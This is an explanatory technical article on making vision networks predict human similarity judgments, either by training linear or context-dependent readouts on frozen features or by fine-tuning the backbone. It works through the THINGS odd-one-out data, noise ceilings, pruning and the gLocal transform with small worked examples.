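# Fitting human similarity judgments with a readout on frozen features or by fine-tuning the network

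## The two ways to make a network predict human judgments

Human similarity judgments are people's reports of how alike things seem. Psychologists have used them for decades to study how the mind organises objects, and more recently researchers have compared them with the activity inside neural networks. A network trained to label photographs can, to a degree, predict which pictures people will find similar, including pictures that nobody has judged. It predicts better after some extra training on human judgments. This training can either fit a small map on top of the network, leaving the network unchanged, or adjust the network's own weights, which are the numbers set by its original training.

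### Features and similarity

The pretrained network, or backbone, turns an image into a feature vector, an ordered list of often several hundred or a few thousand numbers, each giving the activity of one unit in a late layer. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brains in the same terms. Each neuron is one axis of a space, each object is a point in it, and the distances between points show which distinctions between objects the neural code preserves and which it discards.

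The simplest measure of similarity between two feature vectors is the dot product, which multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the results. Take *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (6, 8). Their dot product is 18 + 32 = 50, while the dot product of *a* with itself is only 25, so by this measure *a* resembles *b* more than it resembles itself, because *b* is longer. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths. Here that gives 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because *a* and *b* point in the same direction. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two measures on a wide range of vision networks, and cosine nearly always matched people's choices as well as the dot product or better.

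Neither formula can reproduce every pattern in human similarity judgments. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, recall two old objections to treating similarity as distance: people may judge Korea to be more similar to China than China is to Korea, and a cat and a dog may seem more alike once a bird is added to the set. The cosine of two fixed vectors doesn't depend on their order or on the other items in the set. Kriegeskorte and Mur reply that a geometric model can still handle such judgments if context can change the weight of each axis, but a plain feature vector has no context-dependent weights.

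### Three ways to ask people

The most direct method is to show someone a pair of images and ask for a similarity rating on a scale. But *n* images make (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 images, 4,950 for 100, and about 1.7 million for the 1,854 images of the largest dataset in this field. Raters also cannot see their earlier answers, so they may start to use the scale differently over a long session.

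Kriegeskorte and Mur proposed a quicker task. Participants drag pictures around a computer screen and put similar ones close together, so each placement expresses several judgments at once. A screen has only two dimensions, and people's sense of similarity probably has more, so participants then arrange subsets of the pictures. An algorithm chooses these subsets to spread out pictures that were placed too close together for their distances to be informative. The method then combines all the arrangements into one similarity estimate per pair. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) used two small datasets collected this way, one with 118 images and one with 144, each with 20 participants.

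In an odd-one-out triplet task, the participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to naming the most similar pair. This is less demanding than rating similarity because participants don't have to turn an impression into a number or interpret a scale in the same way as each other. The third image provides the context for comparing the other two. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which used a close variant of the task, participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Averaging over many third images gives a similarity for the pair that doesn't depend on any single context.

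Researchers can give a network the same test by computing the cosine for each of the three pairs and counting the image outside the highest-scoring pair as the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human answer. Guessing scores one third. The floor is a little higher for models that name a position in words. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports small vision-language models that name nearly the same position every time and still score 0.39 on its object triplets, because the human answer is in that position about that often.

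Ratings and arrangements give a number for each pair of images instead of a choice, and researchers usually compare these numbers with a network's features using representational similarity analysis. Neuroscientists introduced this method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. The researcher takes a fixed set of images, makes two tables of the dissimilarity between every pair, one from people's judgments and one from the network's features, and then correlates the entries. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on rank order. Because the method compares only distances, nobody has to work out which unit in the network corresponds to which neuron or mental property.

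### The THINGS data and its noise ceiling

Much of the evidence in this field comes from one collection of triplets. For *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) used one photograph of each of 1,854 concrete objects that have a name in American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw three photographs at a time and clicked the odd one out. The team told them to focus on the object in each photograph but gave no criterion for choosing. Workers earned ten cents for every twenty choices, and the median choice took under three seconds. The team excluded about 15% of the responses because they came from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who reported their age inconsistently. That left 4,699,160 responses from 12,340 people.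 Some earlier papers, including the 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, use a first batch of 1.46 million responses.

Even the full set covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, though each pair of images appears about eight times on average. Hebart and colleagues fitted 66 numbers per image directly to the choices, without a network, and predicted held-out choices with 64.13% accuracy. This method can't describe a picture outside the 1,854 because it learns from the choices alone, not the pixels. The practical reason to use a network is that it accepts any picture.

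The sampling also limits what can be learned from the data. Three objects drawn at random from such a broad list are usually of quite different kinds, so Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, take the choices to reflect broad categories more than fine detail. The judgments therefore provide much more information about the feature space's global structure (where broad groups such as animals and tools lie relative to each other) than about its local structure (which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours). They do contain some finer information, since going from 1.46 to 4.7 million responses improved Hebart and colleagues' predictions of similarity within a category, such as among vehicles, on seven of eight outside datasets. But because each object has only one photograph, no triplet compares two pictures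 of the same object.

A cat, a dog and a candelabra are an easy triplet, but people often disagree about harder ones, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. This disagreement limits the score of any model. To measure it, Hebart and colleagues showed sets of 1,000 triplets to many people each. If 15 out of 25 people pick the knife, the best a model can do is to pick it too and agree with 60% of them. The average of this best possible agreement over all the triplets is the noise ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach. Their three sets gave ceilings between 67.67% and 68.91%, and other papers quote 67.22% or 66.67%, so "about 67%" is a fair summary. Hebart and colleagues point out that the ceiling is probably slightly too high, because the calculation always uses the answer that happened to be most common in the sample. An accuracy of 61% on THINGS is more than four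 fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to a model that gives everyone the same answer. When people saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 triplets later, they gave the same answer 86.34% of the time. Memory may have raised this figure, and Hebart and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and that a model of one individual could exceed 67%. A test that scores models against the majority answer instead of single responses needs its own ceiling, so percentages from different tests cannot be compared directly.

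### Training a readout or the backbone

Better networks did not turn out to be more human-like as a matter of course. Among the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues compared in 2022, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard photograph-labelling benchmark, had almost no correlation with odd-one-out accuracy (*r* = 0.099), and larger models did no better than smaller ones. What a network had learned from, and with what objective, mattered more. A recent result points the same way: in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), a network trained to sort images into only eight broad classes matched the THINGS similarities better than every pretrained model in the comparison. Designing the original training differently is thus one route. For somebody who already has a good backbone and wants to fit it to people, the choice is between these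 two:

```
Readout:      image → backbone (frozen)  → features → readout (trained)  → prediction
Fine-tuning:  image → backbone (trained) → features → readout (optional) → prediction
```

A readout is a small map, either a linear transform or a small network, that researchers train on the features of a frozen backbone. A linear readout is a matrix of weights *W* that turns the feature vector *x* into *Wx*, and researchers compute similarities from the new vectors. Training adjusts *W* to give high probability to the choices people made. The readout mostly reweights the features. Cosine similarity on the raw features weights them all equally, whereas people may care a great deal about whether something is alive and hardly at all about its background. Because the backbone is frozen, it has to process each image only once, and its original features remain available as the readout's input.

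Fine-tuning is further training that changes the backbone's weights. It can alter the network's response to an image at every layer, so it can create distinctions that the original features lacked and that no map on top of those features could supply. It can also remove distinctions, and the original features can then be recovered only from a saved copy of the old weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. If a layer's weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 table, LoRA keeps those million numbers fixed and adds the product of two smaller tables, for instance 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Training changes only the 16,000 numbers in the smaller tables. The layer uses the sum as its weights, so the network's features change as they do in other fine-tuning. Removing the smaller tables restores the original network.

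The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for AligNet in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They first fitted a linear map on top of one large network to match the THINGS judgments. They then used the adjusted network as a teacher and fine-tuned other backbones on its similarities for a large number of new images.

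### What the network knew before

A good score on human judgments is compatible with a great deal of damage. A map that sent all photographs of cats to a single point would lose nothing on THINGS, where each object has one photograph, and it would erase every difference between one cat and another. The term for what such a map destroys is a veridical representation: features from which facts about the input can still be read, including facts that people ignore or misjudge. (Whether a model that predicts human mistakes needs to have those mistakes in its features is a separate matter.)

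Kriegeskorte and Kievit distinguish the information present in a representation from the information a simple linear readout can extract, and both from the geometry, meaning the pattern of distances. If a transform shrinks one axis a thousandfold, the information along that axis is still present in principle, but an image's nearest neighbours will hardly depend on it any more, and a classifier that learns from a handful of examples will probably miss it.

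No study checks every fact that an image contains, so researchers measure veridicality by proxies. One is the share of nearest neighbours that survive the transform. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in the original feature space, then counted how often it was still among the closest after the transform. A second common proxy is accuracy on other tasks. They also tested classification from a few labelled examples per class and detection of images that do not belong to a given class, and the AligNet team added tests on unusual or deliberately difficult photographs.

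Retained neighbours and task accuracy are both imperfect proxies. Retained neighbours measure faithfulness to the old features, which were not always right. The AligNet paper describes a network that placed lizards near plants because of their colour and texture, and moving the lizards towards other animals counts as a loss on this measure. Task accuracy, by contrast, can miss real losses. Most of the tasks ask for categories that people invented, so features rearranged to match human judgments may well do better on them while losing information that nobody labelled.

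An approach therefore has to predict human judgments well and preserve what the network has already learned. Its predictions should come close to the noise ceiling on images that weren't used in the fitting. Each THINGS image occurs in some 7,600 of the triplets, so a random split of the triplets would test the model on images already used to fit it. Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects instead. The two requirements can conflict. In preliminary experiments for the 2023 paper, the transforms that best fitted human judgments did slightly worse on other tasks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier literature as showing that fitting a network to human similarity judgments helps it retrieve related images but may hurt its ability to tell classes apart.

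## Fitting a linear readout on frozen features

The simplest readout has one adjustable weight for each feature. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, fitted one to people's similarity ratings of 120 animal photographs. Researchers still follow largely the same steps. They extract the features, choose the form of the map, choose a loss that measures how far its predictions are from people's judgments, add a penalty against overfitting, and test the result on judgments not used in the fit. Their choices at each step have changed a good deal, and the size of the improvement they report depends on those choices.

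### Extracting the features

Peterson and colleagues ran each photograph through three networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, and recorded the activity in the last layer before the class scores. In VGG16, the network that predicted people best, this layer has 4,096 units. They calculated the similarity of two photographs as the dot product of the photographs' features, and compared it with the average of ten people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. They measured the match with R², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. VGG16's raw features reached an R² of 0.43, compared with 0.008 for hand-designed image features of the kind computer vision relied on before deep learning.

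The best layer can depend on whether a readout follows. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the raw class scores of ordinary ImageNet classifiers matched human triplet choices better than the raw features of the layer below. After they fitted a linear map, the layer below nearly always did better. This makes sense because the network computes its class scores from that layer with a linear map, so any linear readout of the scores is also a linear readout of the layer below, which allows many others as well.

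### One weight per feature

VGG16's raw similarities put zebras next to zebras but missed the larger divisions that people made among the animals. Peterson and colleagues reasoned that the network's output layer already reweights the features to solve a classification problem, so a different reweighting of the same features might solve the problem of predicting similarity. Their model is

```
S = F W Fᵀ      or, for one pair of images,      s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk
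```

In *S* = *FWF*ᵀ, each row of *F* contains one image's features, *S* contains the predicted similarity of every pair of images, and *W* is a diagonal matrix with one weight per feature. Each weight scales a feature's contribution to the similarity. Since *W* more often stands for a map applied to the features themselves, *M* is a safer name for the middle matrix. A map *W* on the features gives *M* = *W*ᵀ*W*, so a similarity weight of 4 corresponds to doubling a feature.

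In a made-up example with two features, "animal" and "green", an image of a lizard is (1, 1), a cat is (1, 0) and a leaf is (0, 1). If both features have a weight of 1, the lizard is as similar to the leaf as to the cat, since both dot products are 1. If people rate the similarity of lizard and cat at 2, lizard and leaf at 0.5, and cat and leaf at 0, a weight of 2 for "animal" and 0.5 for "green" reproduces all three ratings.

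Finding the weights is an ordinary regression problem. Each pair of images is one data point, the rating is the value to predict, and the predictors are the products of the two images' values on each feature. The 120 animals make 7,140 pairs, and the regression fits 4,096 weights to them. With so many weights, some will fit noise in these particular ratings. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which adds to the squared error a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the lizard example, a penalty strength of 0.25 shrinks the weights from 2 and 0.5 to 1.6 and 0.4.

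On pairs left out of the fit, R² rose from 0.43 to 0.84 for VGG16, and from 0.32 to 0.69 and from 0.35 to 0.72 for the other two networks. The hand-designed features reached only 0.09, so reweighting helps only where the features already contain information relevant to the judgments. When the team gave each photograph the features of another chosen at random and repeated the procedure, R² stayed below 0.01, so the improvement did not come merely from having 4,096 free weights.

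The same paper contains an early sign that fitting the readout can make features less useful for classification. Peterson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 19 kinds of animals apart in a new set of 1,740 photographs, once with the original VGG16 features and once with features rescaled to fit the similarity ratings. The classifier's score, which they also give as R², was 0.94 with the original features and 0.89 with the rescaled ones.

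### Diagonal, full and low-rank maps

A diagonal *M* can only stretch or shrink the network's existing axes. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) object in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* that these axes are arbitrary. The output layer computes class scores as weighted sums of the features, so rotating the feature space and the output weights together would change neither the classifications nor the dot products between images. But a diagonal readout fitted in the rotated space could do much better or much worse.

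The lizard example shows how diagonal weights can fail. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new features (animal + green)/√2 and (animal − green)/√2. The lizard becomes (1.41, 0), the cat (0.71, 0.71) and the leaf (0.71, −0.71). The cat and the leaf now differ only in the second feature, where the lizard is zero, so no diagonal weights can make the lizard more similar to one than to the other. A full matrix can, because it also has weights for products of different features. With 1.25 in both diagonal entries and 0.75 in the other two, the lizard's similarity is again 2 to the cat and 0.5 to the leaf.

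The objection is somewhat too strong for VGG16. Each unit in this layer sets its own negative values to zero, so training does not treat all rotations of the space alike, and single units may well represent something meaningful. But the distinctions people care about are not guaranteed to line up with single units.

A full matrix on 4,096 features has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries, which is probably why Peterson and colleagues avoided it. Attarian and colleagues tested how much this size matters, using judgments of 208 bird photographs from 16 species. Participants saw a query bird and chose the more similar of two other birds, or the two most similar of eight. Choosing two of eight counts as twelve comparisons, because each chosen bird was judged more similar to the query than each of the six rejected ones. There were 112,784 comparisons in total, and guessing would get half of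 them right.

Before fitting, the team also chose less arbitrary axes for the feature space. They ran principal component analysis on the features of 23,400 other bird photographs. This method finds the direction along which the features vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They used the first *k* directions as the new axes and fitted a diagonal, symmetric or unconstrained *M* in that space.

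VGG16's raw features predicted 67.8% of the choices. Peterson and colleagues' method, which uses diagonal weights on the original axes, reached 78.0%. Attarian and colleagues had tuned its penalty on the test comparisons to give it the best possible chance. A general linear map beat a diagonal one for every *k* they tried, and the best model reached 90.3%. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons did not drop even when it had about 185 free parameters per training comparison.

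That last result surprised the team, who suggest that a linear map is too rigid to fit noise freely. The way they counted comparisons may have contributed. One person's single decision about nine birds can produce up to twelve comparisons, and unless the split kept those together, some held-out comparisons were closely related to ones in the training data.

A low-rank map falls between a diagonal and a full matrix, and it limits the number of directions in feature space that the similarity can depend on. Keeping 2,048 principal components instead of 4,096 cuts the matrix to a quarter of its size, and this did not reduce accuracy on the bird data. The map can be much smaller still. With 32 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 131,000 entries and can use any 32 directions, including directions that don't lie along any of the original axes.

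The unconstrained *M* also allows the similarity of *A* to *B* to differ from the similarity of *B* to *A*. If the entry for "animal" in the query and "green" in the other image is 1 and the reverse entry is 0, then the cat resembles the leaf when the cat is the query, but not when the leaf is. Attarian and colleagues found that the unconstrained matrix predicted choices better than the symmetric one, and they connect this with the old finding that people's similarity judgments depend on which item comes first.

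The evidence for asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because the unconstrained matrix could also give directions negative weights. Attarian and colleagues built the symmetric matrix as *V*ᵀ*V*, which rules such weights out. Some of the unconstrained matrix's advantage could therefore come from directions in which a shared feature makes two birds seem less alike. Testing a symmetric matrix that allows negative weights would have separated the two explanations.

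### From ratings to choices

Squared error suits numerical ratings. Choices don't provide a number to fit, so researchers turn similarities into probabilities and look for the map that makes people's choices most probable. For the bird task, Attarian and colleagues take the difference between the query's similarities to the two candidates and pass it through a logistic function, which gives 50% when the similarities are equal and approaches 100% as the difference grows.

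An odd-one-out triplet has three possible answers, one for each pair that could be the most similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues (in 2022) used the softmax, the extension of the logistic function to more than two options:

```
p(i and j are the most similar pair) = exp(S_ij) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))
S_ij = (W x_i) · (W x_j)
```

In the lizard example with equal weights, the similarities are 1 for lizard and cat, 1 for lizard and leaf, and 0 for cat and leaf. The softmax gives the first two pairs a probability of 0.42 each of being the most similar pair, and the third 0.16. With weights of 2 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.74 for lizard and cat, 0.16 for lizard and leaf, and 0.10 for cat and leaf.

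The loss for one triplet is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's answer. The new weights lower the loss from 0.86 to 0.31 if someone picks the leaf as the odd one out, but raise it from 0.86 to 1.81 if the next person picks the cat. Training minimizes the average loss over all responses, and for a single triplet this average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who gave each answer. If 74%, 16% and 10% of people choose the three pairs, weights of 2 and 0.5 nearly minimize the average loss. The loss therefore depends on how much people disagree, while odd-one-out accuracy uses only the model's top answer.

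The fit uses dot products even though cosine similarity works better on raw features. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax cannot assign any pair a probability above about 79%. With dot products, the map can lengthen the feature vectors, which allows more confident predictions. Models that normalize their vectors usually multiply the similarities by a constant for the same purpose.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also used ridge regression to predict each of 45 VICE dimensions from a network's features. VICE is a method that learns these dimensions from the triplets alone, and they describe, for example, how strongly a THINGS image has to do with animals, vehicles or sport. For most networks, the regression predicted the most important dimensions well, with R² above 0.7, but did worse on minor ones such as sports and royal objects. Across networks, the resulting odd-one-out accuracy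 correlated at *r* = 0.98 with that of the map fitted directly to choices, so the choice of target makes little difference to which backbones look good. The regression scored slightly higher, but VICE had learned from all the images, including the test images, which gave the regression some information about them.

### Penalties and new images

The triplet fit needs a penalty too. Muttenthaler and colleagues started *W* with entries close to zero, added a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared entries, and tuned the penalty's strength for each network. This penalty pulls *W* towards zero rather than towards a map that leaves the features unchanged. If people's choices never depend on some direction in feature space, nothing in the data offsets the penalty, so the fit shrinks that direction towards zero. A readout fitted this way is a naive transform, and it can remove distinctions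 that the backbone had learned.

How the researcher holds out test data can matter as much as the penalty. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, extended the work to six sets of 120 photographs, with more than 1,200 participants and 428,400 ratings. In their main test they held out pairs at random, so nearly every photograph also appeared in pairs used for fitting. They then ran a stricter control in which no photograph appeared in both the fitting and test pairs. The table gives R² for VGG, the best network, and the reliability of the human ratings.

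| Image set | Raw features | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

On average, reweighting raises R² from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs but only to 0.49 for new images. Around three fifths of the apparent gain therefore depended on having seen the same photographs before. (The raw score for animals is higher than the 0.43 of the first paper, perhaps because the team now standardized each feature before comparing images.)

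Weights learned on one kind of object also transferred badly to others. Weights fitted to animals gave an R² of 0.02 for furniture and 0.11 for fruits, well below the 0.19 and 0.27 of the raw features. A set of fruit photographs provides little information about which features matter for chairs. When Peterson and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all six image sets together, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.60. They report similar success in predicting each set from the other five, but their figure for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the reliability of the human fruit ratings, so it is hard to interpret.

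They had better evidence that the weights capture something general. They took 120 new photographs of each kind and sorted them by computer into two, three or four groups, using either the raw or the reweighted similarities. Other participants then learned the groups by trial and error, pressing a key for each photograph and finding out whether they were right. Participants were more accurate when the groups were based on reweighted features, but with hand-designed features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

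Attarian and colleagues also ran the stricter test, using bird photographs that were not used in the fit. Accuracy dropped, but the ranking of the models did not change. The 90.3% was measured on new comparisons of photographs that were used in the fit.

Splitting triplets by image discards much of the data. Muttenthaler and colleagues assigned two thirds of the 1,854 THINGS objects to training and one third to testing, and had to discard every triplet that mixed the two. The chance that all three objects in a triplet are training objects is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, and the chance that all three are test objects is 1 in 27. Of 1.46 million responses, about 433,000 remained for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

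Even in this test, the linear map helped many kinds of networks. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and the noise ceiling was about 67%. CLIP ViT-L/14, trained to match images with their captions, rose from 46.71% to 60.64%. A very large network trained on about three billion labelled photographs rose from 53.94% to 61.18%. A much smaller one, trained on ImageNet with a favourable objective, rose from 52.82% to 56.73%, and AlexNet, the oldest, rose from 50.47% to 53.84%.

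After fitting, the networks trained on captions or on the three billion photographs all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the caption models alone differed more than tenfold in the amount of training data. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data of the same kind would probably not raise scores to VICE's 64% or to the ceiling. They thought substantial progress might need additional supervision while the network is learning. However, they had tried only linear maps, and a small nonlinear network might extract more from the same features.

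The gains extended beyond the triplet task. The team applied the maps, without refitting, to the two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen. Agreement with the human arrangements improved substantially on both, although the people, pictures and task were different. This is stronger evidence than a good score on held-out triplets, because a map that had only captured patterns specific to the triplet task would not have improved agreement on these datasets.

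### Weights of zero or one

Pruning is a readout in which every weight is 0 or 1, so it keeps each feature unchanged or drops it. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, prefer pruning to reweighting because thousands of small weight adjustments are hard to interpret, whereas researchers can examine the retained units directly, for instance by looking at which images activate them most.

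Their algorithm first scores each unit by how much it contributes to the match between the network's similarities and the human ratings. It then adds units one at a time, starting with the most useful, and stops where the match is best. Because it scores each unit separately, it doesn't search for combinations that work well together.

Bavaresco and colleagues applied pruning to a related network, VGG-19, using the six image sets of Peterson and colleagues. Pruning kept between 543 and 928 of the 4,096 units. R² rose from 0.34 to 0.60 for animals, from 0.19 to 0.49 for the mixed set and from 0.07 to 0.19 for furniture. These scores come from the same ratings that guided the pruning, so they overstate how well the method would perform on new ratings. For out-of-sample performance, the team cites its earlier work, in which pruning raised R² for animals from 0.61 to 0.75 and kept about a fifth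 of the units.

The pruning kept different units for different categories of object. Excluding the mixed set, it kept only one unit for all five categories and removed about 1,500 in every category. The units kept for fruits responded most to photographs of fruit, and those kept for furniture responded most to man-made objects with straight lines. Bavaresco and colleagues infer that no common core of features underlies similarity across categories.

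Some of this would happen by chance. With five random sets of the same sizes, we would expect about 1,600 units to be in none of the sets and at most one to be in all five. The paper reports that the overlap between two sets is slightly above chance, but on its overlap measure, random sets of these sizes would score about 0.14 to 0.20, and most of the observed values are within a few hundredths of that range. The clear exception is fruits and vegetables, whose sets overlap twice as much as random ones would. Many units in such a network carry overlapping information, so two quite different sets could still carry much the same information.

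Bavaresco and colleagues recognized this problem and compared what the selections represent. They used each set of retained units to represent 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then found the main direction of variation in each representation. The photographs' positions along these directions correlated at 0.90 between the fruit and vegetable sets, but at only 0.14 between the fruit and transportation sets. This is better evidence that different categories draw on different parts of the feature space than the overlap counts are, and it fits the poor transfer from animals to furniture.

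A second experiment found a similar difference within categories, where the units that best predicted ratings of very similar pairs differed from those that best predicted ratings of dissimilar pairs. Comparing a gorilla with another primate may depend on the face and hair, whereas comparing it with a zebra may depend on the shape of the whole body. A single set of weights has to fit both kinds of comparison, so it can't be the best fit for each.

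### What one fixed linear map cannot express

A fixed map can reproduce some effects of context. People's view of chrome and moonstone changes with the third material, and the map can match this without altering any similarity, because chrome and tin form the stronger pair when tin is the third material. But it can't give a different answer for the same three images when something else in the situation changes. In the lizard example, a display full of plants might lead people to group the lizard with the leaf. A fixed map can't also match that choice, because it has only one set of weights and would need weights such as 0.5 and 2 in place of 2 and 0.5.

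Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a readout whose weights depend on an additional context image. It has two parts. The first is a fixed linear map, the same for every context, followed by scaling all vectors to length 1. The second computes the similarity of images *i* and *j* in context *c* as

```
s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j      with      A_c = B_cᵀ B_c
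```

A single linear layer maps the frozen backbone's features of the context image to the matrix *B_c*. *B_c* has only 16 or 32 rows for 768 features, so the similarity in each context depends on at most 32 directions, but these directions can change with the context. The three context-dependent similarities go into the same softmax as before.

The judgments came from an existing dataset in which participants saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to the query. Born and colleagues formed triplets from the two chosen images and one rejected image, with the rejected image as the odd one out and the query as the context. Each trial gives six such triplets. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model groups the two vehicles and leaves out the dog. With a deer as the query, people left out the canoe, and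 so did the context-sensitive model.

They tested three backbones, DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer (ViT), each in its original form and in the version fine-tuned by the AligNet team. Odd-one-out accuracy on held-out trials was:

| Backbone | Raw features | Fixed map | Context-dependent map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
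| SigLIP | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, AligNet | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

Context improves accuracy over the fixed map by 7 to 10 percentage points in every row. (The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 15%, which is relative to the fixed map's accuracy.) With a fixed linear map, the original features of DINOv2 and SigLIP do nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones, but those of the ViT fall 12 points short. This suggests that fine-tuning the ViT made information available that a linear map could not extract from the original network.

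The test is weaker evidence for shifting weights than the size of the gain suggests. Participants had to find the two images closest to the query, so the query largely determines the right answer, but the fixed-map model never receives it. Suppose *B_c* had a single row, equal to the query's features. The similarity of two images would then be the product of their similarities to the query, and as long as these are positive, the most similar pair would be the two images nearest to the query. The context-dependent model can therefore learn the participants' task without changing what makes two images alike. An informative baseline would keep the features fixed and reject the image least similar to the query, but Born and colleagues compare their model only with models that ignore the query.

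Born and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in how they built the triplets. People who pick two images as closest to the query have not said that those two resemble each other, and the two may be close to the query for different reasons, one for its colour and the other for its shape. The researchers split the data by trial, so the same photograph could appear in both training and test data. Although the weights change with the query, *A_c* is symmetric, so the model still gives *A* and *B* the same similarity in either order. For tasks in which people compare one image with a reference, Born and colleagues expect adding the asymmetry to improve the predictions further.

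## Restricting the readout so that similar images stay close

A readout fitted only to human choices can lose distinctions that don't affect those choices. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues developed the gLocal (global-local) transform to try to prevent this loss while still predicting human choices better than the original features do. Like the naive transform, it is a linear map on frozen features, and the two differ only in what the training penalizes.

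They expected human judgments to help because ordinary training does little to constrain the global structure of a feature space. A classifier needs features that let a linear layer separate the ImageNet classes, but the classes can lie anywhere relative to each other, so tabby cats need not be closer to other cats than to raccoons. CLIP's contrastive training pulls each image towards its caption and away from others. Once a cluster of images is far enough from everything else, moving it somewhere else hardly changes the loss.

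This produces some odd distances in CLIP ViT-L/14. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the THINGS photographs of a cat and a traffic light is 0.285, while the distance between those of an otter and a warthog is 0.305. These pairs are among those the naive transform moved most, so they are extreme cases.

### Three objectives

Each of the three transforms in the paper turns a feature vector *x* into *Wx* + *b*. For CLIP ViT-L/14, *W* is a 768 by 768 matrix with about 590,000 entries, and *b* is a vector added to every image. All three use the triplet loss, the average negative log-probability of people's choices, written here as L_global. They differ in the other terms:

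```
Naive:    L_global + λ‖W‖²
Global:   L_global + λ‖W − mI‖²
gLocal:   (1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²
```

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and *m* is the average of the diagonal entries of *W*.

In the naive objective, λ controls how strongly the penalty shrinks *W*. With λ at zero, *W* fits the training choices as closely as it can and may overfit. With a very large λ, *W* shrinks to zero, so every image maps to the same point *b* and the model gives each pair in a triplet a probability of one third.

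The global objective pulls *W* towards *mI* instead of zero. Multiplying by *mI* scales every vector by the same factor, so the cosines don't change. *m* needs to be fitted freely because longer vectors give more confident predictions. For a given *W*, the penalty is smallest when *m* is the average of the diagonal entries. Setting λ to zero gives the naive objective without its penalty, while a very large λ gives back the original features, except for the common factor *m* and the common shift *b*.

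For example, suppose there are only two features, and *W* multiplies "animal" by 3 and "pose" by *w*. If people ignore pose in their choices, fitting those choices lowers *w*, because differences in pose only add noise to the predictions. The naive penalty is proportional to 9 + *w*², so it also favors shrinking *w* to 0. The global penalty is proportional to (3 − *w*)²/2, which falls from 4.5 at *w* = 0 to 0 at *w* = 3. It therefore favors a larger *w*, and the features keep some sensitivity to pose.

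The gLocal objective adds a term that compares each image's neighbours before and after the transform. For each ImageNet training image, it computes the cosine similarities to all the other images in the original space and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. It does the same in the transformed space. The term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is lowest when they are equal. It uses no labels or human judgments.

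A photograph of a tabby cat might have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a second tabby, 0.7 to a Siamese cat and 0.2 to a truck. The softmax divides these similarities by a temperature τ and converts them to shares, which are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001 when τ is 0.1. If the transform changes nothing, the loss is 0.37. If it lowers the similarity of the two tabbies from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises to 1.90. If it instead lowers the similarity to the truck by the same amount, the loss stays at 0.37. The loss therefore penalizes separating the tabbies much more than moving the truck further away.

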